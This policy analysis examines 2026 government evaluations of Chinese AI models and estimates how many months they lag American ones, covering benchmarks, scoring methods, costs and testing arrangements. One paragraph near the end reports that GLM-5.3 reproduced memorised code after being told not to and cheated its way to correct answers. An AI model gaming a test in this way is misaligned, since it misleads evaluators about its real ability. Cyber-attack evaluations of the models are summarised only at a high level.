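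The check is useful but narrow, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test, whereas in the software and cyber tests the model works as an agent and takes many steps with tools. CAISI mentions no similar check on an agent test. It warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. The American models worked under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair unless the agent software suits some models better than others. Even the choice of prompt can affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), mathematics scores were 5–10 percent lower without a prompt that the developer had supplied.

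CAISI also limited the number of weighted tokens each model could use on an agent task, to 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million for the other two agent tests. The weighted total is the sum of all output tokens, 23 percent of distinct input tokens, and 2 percent of all input tokens, including those the agent sends again at every step. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, but takes in 9 million altogether through repetition, uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 180,000 = 495,000 weighted tokens, just under the SWE-Bench Verified limit.

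A budget in dollars would have let V4 Pro work for longer than the American models, because DeepSeek charges so little for re-read text. But more time might not have changed the ranking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of V4 Pro on cyber tasks by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. The American models that matched V4 Pro at 2.5 million tokens per attempt also matched it at 50 million.

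### Nine benchmarks in five domains

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
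| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a set that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking exercises. V4 Pro attempted only some of these, and CAISI estimated its result on the rest with the statistical model described below, so its score of 32 percent is less certain than the other scores.

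The mathematics tests are of little use for measuring a lag because every model scored at least 90 percent. Tests this easy can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far another model exceeds it.

### Why DeepSeek's figures implied two months

DeepSeek found V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March, on benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected. CAISI's results partly support this. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks and trailed it by one point on GPQA, five on SWE-Bench Verified, and 14 to 17 on the remaining three.

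One possible explanation is that V4 Pro was trained on public test questions, or on material very like them. The software scores fit this, since V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the held-out one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

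But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public too, and V4 Pro did badly on it. PortBench differs from SWE-Bench in its tasks as well as its secrecy, since it involves rewriting whole programs rather than fixing single bugs. V4 Pro may be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new problems in the style of SWE-Bench. If V4 Pro's score fell much further than Opus 4.6's, familiarity with the public questions would be the more likely cause.

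### The scoring model

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time.

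Under this formula, a model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI publishes abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference/400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The difference of 460 points gives 10^1.15, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times higher. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or about 93 percent. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

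| V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 43% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are 11 to 18 times higher.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving an individual task, not to the odds implied by a whole benchmark's score. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent, so their odds differ by a factor of only 4.5. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and better models gain little on tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible. For example, if V4 Pro solved three tasks 1, 50 and 99 percent of the time, its average would be 50 percent. GPT-5.5 would solve them about 12, 93 and 99.9 percent of the time, for an average of only 69 percent.

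The formula's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but scored 39 points lower on the hacking exercises, so 800 averages quite different levels of skill. Statisticians can fit several abilities per model, which would produce several lags. CAISI preferred a single ability because it is simple and predicts results well.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard tools for fitting these formulas were made for human exams. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's data fit that description, with 35 models and 774 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified alone. However, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in a NIST report that explicit statistical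 models make benchmark results more reliable, partly because they help testers measure uncertainty. Publishing a margin of 28 points is better than publishing none, but the margin does not include the effect of choosing different benchmarks.

### From a score to months

CAISI estimates the lag by plotting each model's score against its release date. It draws one trend line through the American frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier American model, and another through their Chinese equivalents. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

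Comparing two models gives a rough rate of progress. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, so GPT-5's score must be near 800. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. American models therefore gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, the published margin of 28 points equals about half a month of progress, far too little to explain the disagreement with DeepSeek.

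Part of the disagreement is about how to define the lag. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before GPT-5.5 but scored 261 points lower, which is nearly five months of progress at the trend's 54 points a month. Even if V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 exactly, its lag measured from this trend would have been closer to five months than two. DeepSeek's comparison implies two months because it counts from the release of the models V4 Pro matched, at least one of which was below the trend.

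### How the choice of tests moves the lag

CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. CAISI ran only one abstract-reasoning test on V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2, so that test counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests together. Plain averages of the percentages are cruder than CAISI's formula, but they show the effect of this weighting. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 if all nine benchmarks count equally, and 7.7 points behind if each domain counts equally. Leaving out abstract reasoning reduces the second gap to 5.3 points.

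Equal weighting of domains is a reasonable default, because otherwise anyone could change the result by adding more mathematics tests. But equal weights aren't based on what officials need to know. For an official responsible for network security, the cyber tests should count for much more than a fifth.

CAISI's July report suggests that the choice of tests matters in practice. It found GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives both results, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 did slightly worse. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro scored 32 percent, a partly estimated figure.

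These differences seem too small to account for the four months of American progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. CAISI had also changed the tests. The July list drops abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's three weak areas, and adds a test of building software exploits. The new list probably explains some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six. CAISI could settle this by scoring both models on both lists.

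Scores based on few tests are also less certain. CAISI gave Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, a wider margin of error for cyber skills than it gave other models because it had tested Kimi K3 on only one cyber benchmark.

### The price comparison

CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved and used the developers' own prices:

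| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Re-read input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

It left out PortBench, because its cost method couldn't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

The choice of GPT-5.4 mini is open to criticism. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding expensive models in advance makes the comparison unlikely to show a large price advantage for DeepSeek.

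UK AISI, which did not exclude models by price, compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a model with similar cyber skills, on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. CAISI's comparison suits a company looking for the cheapest American alternative to V4 Pro, while UK AISI's is more useful for estimating how much an attacker could save by switching to an open-weight model.

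### CAISI's earlier tests

CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises that evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of the benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software and cyber tasks. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use and far easier to hijack. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than at least one American model, GPT-5.4 mini.

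In December 2025 CAISI published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model released the month before. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's scores for the successive models show how uneven the progress had been:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
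| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on the mathematics test and far lower on Cybench. V4 Pro had much the same profile five months later, on a different set of cyber tests, so its weak cyber result is less likely to be an accident of one new benchmark.

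The December test also covered censorship and adoption. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Although it was China's most capable model at the time, in its first month it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period. The V4 Pro evaluation covered only capability and price, so it would give an official no new information on deployment.

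### Criticism of CAISI's position and methods

Critics can point to CAISI's place in the Commerce Department and to the AI Action Plan's aim of securing American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, but an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, shows it holding fairly steady.

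Even CAISI's chart is open to interpretation. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* reads it as two lines with similar slopes and different starting points. That reading puts R1 at about 150 in January 2025, which means Chinese models gained roughly 43 points a month up to V4 Pro. American models gained about 54 points a month from August 2025. These rates suggest that the gap is widening, but they cover different periods, and the 150 is only an estimate from the chart.

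CAISI's main answer to suspicions of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. This rules out the worst abuse, running many tests and reporting only those DeepSeek failed, but the suite could still have favoured American models from the start. Outsiders could check the commitment more easily if CAISI published the list of benchmarks and their weights before each test. The presentation was less neutral, since the chart contrasting CAISI's results with DeepSeek's includes only CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed.

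Publishing the private PortBench test would let other engineers look for flaws, but it would also let developers train on it. As of May, CAISI had given only a brief description of the test and promised a longer one. ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation wrote, offers some reassurance because V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points there and by 16 on PortBench. CAISI could also let a few outside engineers inspect PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

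There is little sign that CAISI shaped its findings to please Washington. It reported that a Chinese model was cheaper than the nearest American one, and in July it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. UK AISI, using its own tasks, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were comparable to Opus 4.6's, though it found a larger lag in longer simulated attacks.

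### Other estimates of the lag

Some estimates differ because they cover different groups or periods. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May it reported a four-month lag on the same index, but it was comparing open-weight models with closed ones and counting only from January. The two groupings overlap but are not identical, because Alibaba keeps the weights of some models private and OpenAI has released an open-weight model.

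Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the House Select Committee on China in April that the lag was "generally considered" to be about seven months. He argued that such a consistent lag pointed to distillation. However, the lag has not been very consistent, since seven months is an average and the range is 4 to 14 months.

Epoch's scores also show how uncertain any single estimate of the lag is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November, which implies a five-month lag, but the margin of error on Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the lower figure more than eight months before Kimi, and the upper figure is above GPT-5.5's score, which would mean no lag. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so the true range should be narrower than zero to eight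 months, but five months is still a rough estimate.

How V4 Pro compares with American models also depends on the skill tested. UK AISI gave it 70 short cyber tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old American model that had not been at the cyber frontier. UK AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

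*Prediction*, by the AI vendor Doubleword, examined 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag of open-weight models stayed just under five months, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two. This drop is hard to reconcile with V4 Pro's result on PortBench, unless the coding measures reward something that PortBench doesn't.

Artificial Analysis's overall index produces some of the smallest lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open-weight model to the first closed model with the same score on that index, and puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. CAISI's figure is almost four times as large. The model and its release date are the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the tests and the method.

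Rankings can also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the index in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 when it was announced, against 58 for the leading model, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November its score was 47 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which most likely explains Kimi's eight-point drop. The wider gap also reflects a stronger American model.

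V4 Pro's lag can be measured in two ways. One is the time between the release dates of matching models, which stays at eight months. The other is the time since the earlier of those models was released, which grows until a better Chinese model appears. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore tend to look better for China than one made just before.

A percentage gap is even harder to compare. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, with 81.1 points against 83.4. That gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast American scores on LiveBench were rising.

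The table lists the dated estimates, including several from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings. The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and GPT-5.2's.

| Date | Source | Measure | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | Open-weight and leading models | About 3 months on average |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch index since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average |
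| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks | V4 Pro and American frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch index since January | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| Mid-2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each with a closed model | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
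| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber tasks | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | Open-weight and closed | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | General capability | Open-weight and frontier | 3–6 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg, in The Business Times | LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | 3 percent |
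| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 and closed | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points |

Tom's Hardware also reported that the lag could grow to nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder. A network could score this forecast once new Chinese models appear.

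### What officials do with the number

The size of the lag now matters in the debate over slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. By that reasoning, an eight-month lead would let them slow down twice as much as a four-month lead.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the estimated gap settles much. Several people in Washington said they wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but when asked how large, none could give a clear answer. Qian argues that fears about China's electricity, talent and adoption of AI keep people from feeling safe, even though evaluations consistently find Chinese models months behind.

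The relevant lag for software defenders is in cyber skills, estimated at four to seven months in the 2026 tests. A decision about slowing frontier development depends on general capability and on both countries' unreleased models, which CAISI's test could not cover.

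## Joint testing by agencies and countries

CAISI ran the V4 Pro test itself, but it also chairs a taskforce of specialists from other agencies. In July 2026 it tested a newer Chinese model with UK AISI. As far as is publicly known, these arrangements are the closest the United States has come to the network SCSP proposed. The people involved are mainly testers, though, and their published work on Chinese models covers capability, price and safeguards far more than inputs or intent.

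### The TRAINS taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into CAISI in June 2025, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. The institute took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
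- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cybersecurity agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

Each member was to lend specialists, equipment and other resources. Together they would write new tests, assess national security risks and attack models to find weaknesses. NIST listed the subjects, which range from nuclear and biological weapons to hacking and conventional military uses. It did not assign them to members, but most of the matches are easy to guess. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, NIH scientists can judge whether a biological protocol would work, and CISA knows the companies that run power grids and water systems.

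TRAINS has engineers but few intelligence analysts, while SCSP's network would have had analysts but no engineers. The NSA was the only intelligence agency on TRAINS's founding list. More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026, but NIST did not name the new ones, so the CIA or ODNI may have joined.

The taskforce was designed mainly for American models. Its stated aims included stopping adversaries from misusing American innovation, and its members get their best access through CAISI's agreements with American companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies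 may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

CAISI has nothing comparable for Chinese models, which it can normally test only once outsiders can use them. The AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate these models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the plan when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. The founding statement of TRAINS does not mention foreign models, and the Kimi K3 assessment names only the American and British institutes, though other agencies may have helped without credit. The work on American models is still useful for judging foreign ones. An official who has seen CAISI's results for an unreleased American model has reason to think the American lead is larger than a comparison of public models suggests, although unreleased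 Chinese models may also be stronger than the public ones.

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials wanted publication halted while the government carried out a new executive order. They also had CAISI take down its May announcement about the three companies. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI kept testing and coordinating with other agencies internally, and by mid-July it was publishing on Chinese models again. Jay Clayton, now acting national cyber director, could presumably halt publication again.

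CISA's role has also shrunk. It helped found TRAINS, but in October it was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It was still missing a month later. Experts warned that the task force could therefore struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A finding that a new model can attack such infrastructure is of little use unless it reaches those operators.

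### Kimi K3 in seven days

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so defenders had a few days' notice of the model's cyber capabilities before anyone would be able to download it.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, moving through stages of increasing severity, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

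The 32 percent evidently reflects partial progress, because Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20, a difference far too large to be chance. Kimi K3 may still be able to write a complete exploit occasionally, because a model that succeeded 7 percent of the time would fail on all 41 flaws in about one test out of 20.

The second test was the same 32-step attack on UK AISI's simulated company network that V4 Pro had done badly on. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore probably means completing less than half of the work.

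The average also hides the most worrying result, which is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine therefore stopped at around step 15. Two of the best American models had finished six and seven times out of ten. An attacker who has a one-in-ten chance of success and can start again has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, though Kimi K3's prices may differ.

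This calculation supports only limited conclusions. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the next six. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes appropriately concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

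### What the institutes left out

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and said Kimi K3's hosting set-up had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They did not describe the set-up, but they may have wanted to keep private tasks off servers they didn't control. Waiting for the weights to be released would probably have removed the problem, but the assessment would then have come out after the model was available to download.

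The narrow selection explains the wide margin of error on Kimi K3's overall cyber score. AISI put off its own fuller tests of Kimi K3 until the weights were public. The assessment reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but gives no results on biology, software engineering or general ability.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of GLM-5.2 the month before was much broader and took longer. It found, for example, that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did but might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Testing took 22 days, and CAISI published the results nine days later.

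| Model | Release or announcement | Assessment published | Days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July | 31 | General and cyber capability, safeguards, security |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July | 7 | Two cyber tests, with a finding on safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September | 34 | Cyber capability |

Testers can safely leave out more when the difference between models is large. Two tests were enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models. They give weaker support for ranking it above GLM-5.2, because a lead of 8 percentage points on 41 tasks is only about three tasks. Results on the simulated network also favored Kimi K3, so the ranking is probably right, but an official should not have relied heavily on it in July.

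Later corrections to a preliminary assessment also need to be visible. The online version gives an update date of 12 August but does not list the changes, so anyone who had acted on the July text would have to compare the two versions to find them.

### Zhipu's newest model

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models but about four months behind the leading American systems.

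Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The difference from CAISI's estimate of four months matters here because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3 was January or February. By CAISI's estimate, anyone can now download a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release, but by Epoch's estimate they can't yet.

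Anthropic's own tests support the shorter lag. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that a competitor's free model nearly matched its own, except perhaps to support a case for restrictions. However, the two lags come from different sets of tests, and a model can build exploits well without being able to carry out a long attack.

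In October, the security firm Irregular reported more detailed results. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. In other tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that the model reached correct answers this way, breaking the rules of the test.

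Irregular warned that a test which measures only success can miss whether a model remembered a piece of code or worked it out. To find out, a specialist has to spend time reading what the model did. The difference may not matter to an attacker, but memory is little help in exploiting a flaw that nobody has published, so a score that depends on it will overstate the threat from new attacks.

### The proposal for a 72-hour assessment

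Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that the government should be much faster. Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release by seven leading Chinese developers. A classified or confidential part would follow within 96 hours for the rest of the government and, where appropriate, allies.

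The assessment would use a standard set of tests, which Commerce would develop with the Defense, Energy and State departments. At a minimum, the tests would cover censorship and how easily outsiders can hijack a model or use prompts to bypass its safeguards. Each assessment would also compare the model's capabilities with those of Chinese and American rivals. Remler asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year and wants a formal directive from the commerce secretary to make the deadline binding.

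His main reason is that companies adopt Chinese models before the government has given any view of them. By June, Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing the evaluation. In the meantime, developers could describe their models as they liked. He thinks even a preliminary assessment would be better than none, and that CAISI already has the capacity to move faster if its superiors tell it to. CNAS (2026) counted five assessments by mid-August, so the pace had picked up without a directive.

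Remler also objects to the habit of asking how far behind China is. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better, so he wants tests of whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. The headline finding of the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, was that the model was significantly below the American frontier, but the finding that it completed an attack would have been more useful to a small company with weak defences.

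The GLM-5.2 dates only partly support his view that the delay is a matter of will. Nine of the 31 days came after testing ended, and a directive could have removed those. The other 22 were for testing, and cutting them to three would have meant dropping most of the tests. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 each even with expensive American models. It is harder to find enough people who can set up a new model correctly and check the results.

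Rushed tests also tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because most set-up mistakes lower its score. AISI said that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to get the best performance from each one. A team with three days would have even less time to do this, so the first official statement about a dangerous model could be too reassuring.

Releases also come in clusters. Remler reports that Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released new systems within a few weeks of the 2026 Lunar New Year. Under his rule, CAISI might have to assess several systems at once, and developers who knew this could release together or just before an American holiday. He wants Commerce to announce in advance which developers and systems it will cover. That would help readers trust the selection, but developers could train for a fixed set of tests unless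 CAISI kept the tasks private and replaced them regularly.

The proposal does not specify when the 72 hours begin if a developer releases a model in two stages. Counting from Kimi K3's first release, the deadline would have been 19 July, and the institutes missed it by four days. Counting from the planned release of the weights, it would have been 30 July, and they were a week early. Starting at the first release is better for warning people, because the weights can't be recalled once they are out, but starting at the release of the weights is better for testing, because the government can then run its own copy.

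A different objection has come from China. The introduction to a partial translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) describes the security threats Remler describes as material for lobbying the American state to suppress China. Remler's own aims give this some support. He wants the assessments to inform export controls and other restrictions, and in August he called for the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. Those aims don't make a test result wrong, but readers outside the United States will find it easier to dismiss if the department that publishes it also imposes the restrictions.

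A short cyber assessment within a week would meet most of Remler's purpose if it listed what the testers left out and gave a date for the full version. Three days might be enough for a model that resembles its predecessor, but would be risky for one like GLM-5.3, where the important question was whether it had reached a level nobody had expected in a public model so soon.

### What allied testing added

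UK AISI contributed the simulated network, on which it had already run many American and Chinese models, so Kimi K3's results could be compared with theirs. CAISI contributed its scoring method and its trend lines for the two countries. Neither institute had to build a new test in the week available. They also published nothing secret, so they did not have to deal with the rules that would keep an American analyst from showing a classified finding to a British tester.

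The British signature probably helped outside the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in the same week, Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models other countries should use, and Xi Jinping was promising AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. A government weighing those offers may trust a British assessment of a Chinese model more than an American one, though Britain is not neutral either.

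However, a joint assessment gives readers one finding instead of the two they would get from separate tests. The institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2 was good evidence because each had used its own tasks. They shared the tests for Kimi K3, so a mistake in the set-up would have affected both. The institutes could keep the benefits of each approach by publishing a quick joint result and then running their fuller tests separately.

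Countries may eventually be able to share private tests as well. In March, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods work across borders, an ally could run a held-out benchmark without being able to read it.

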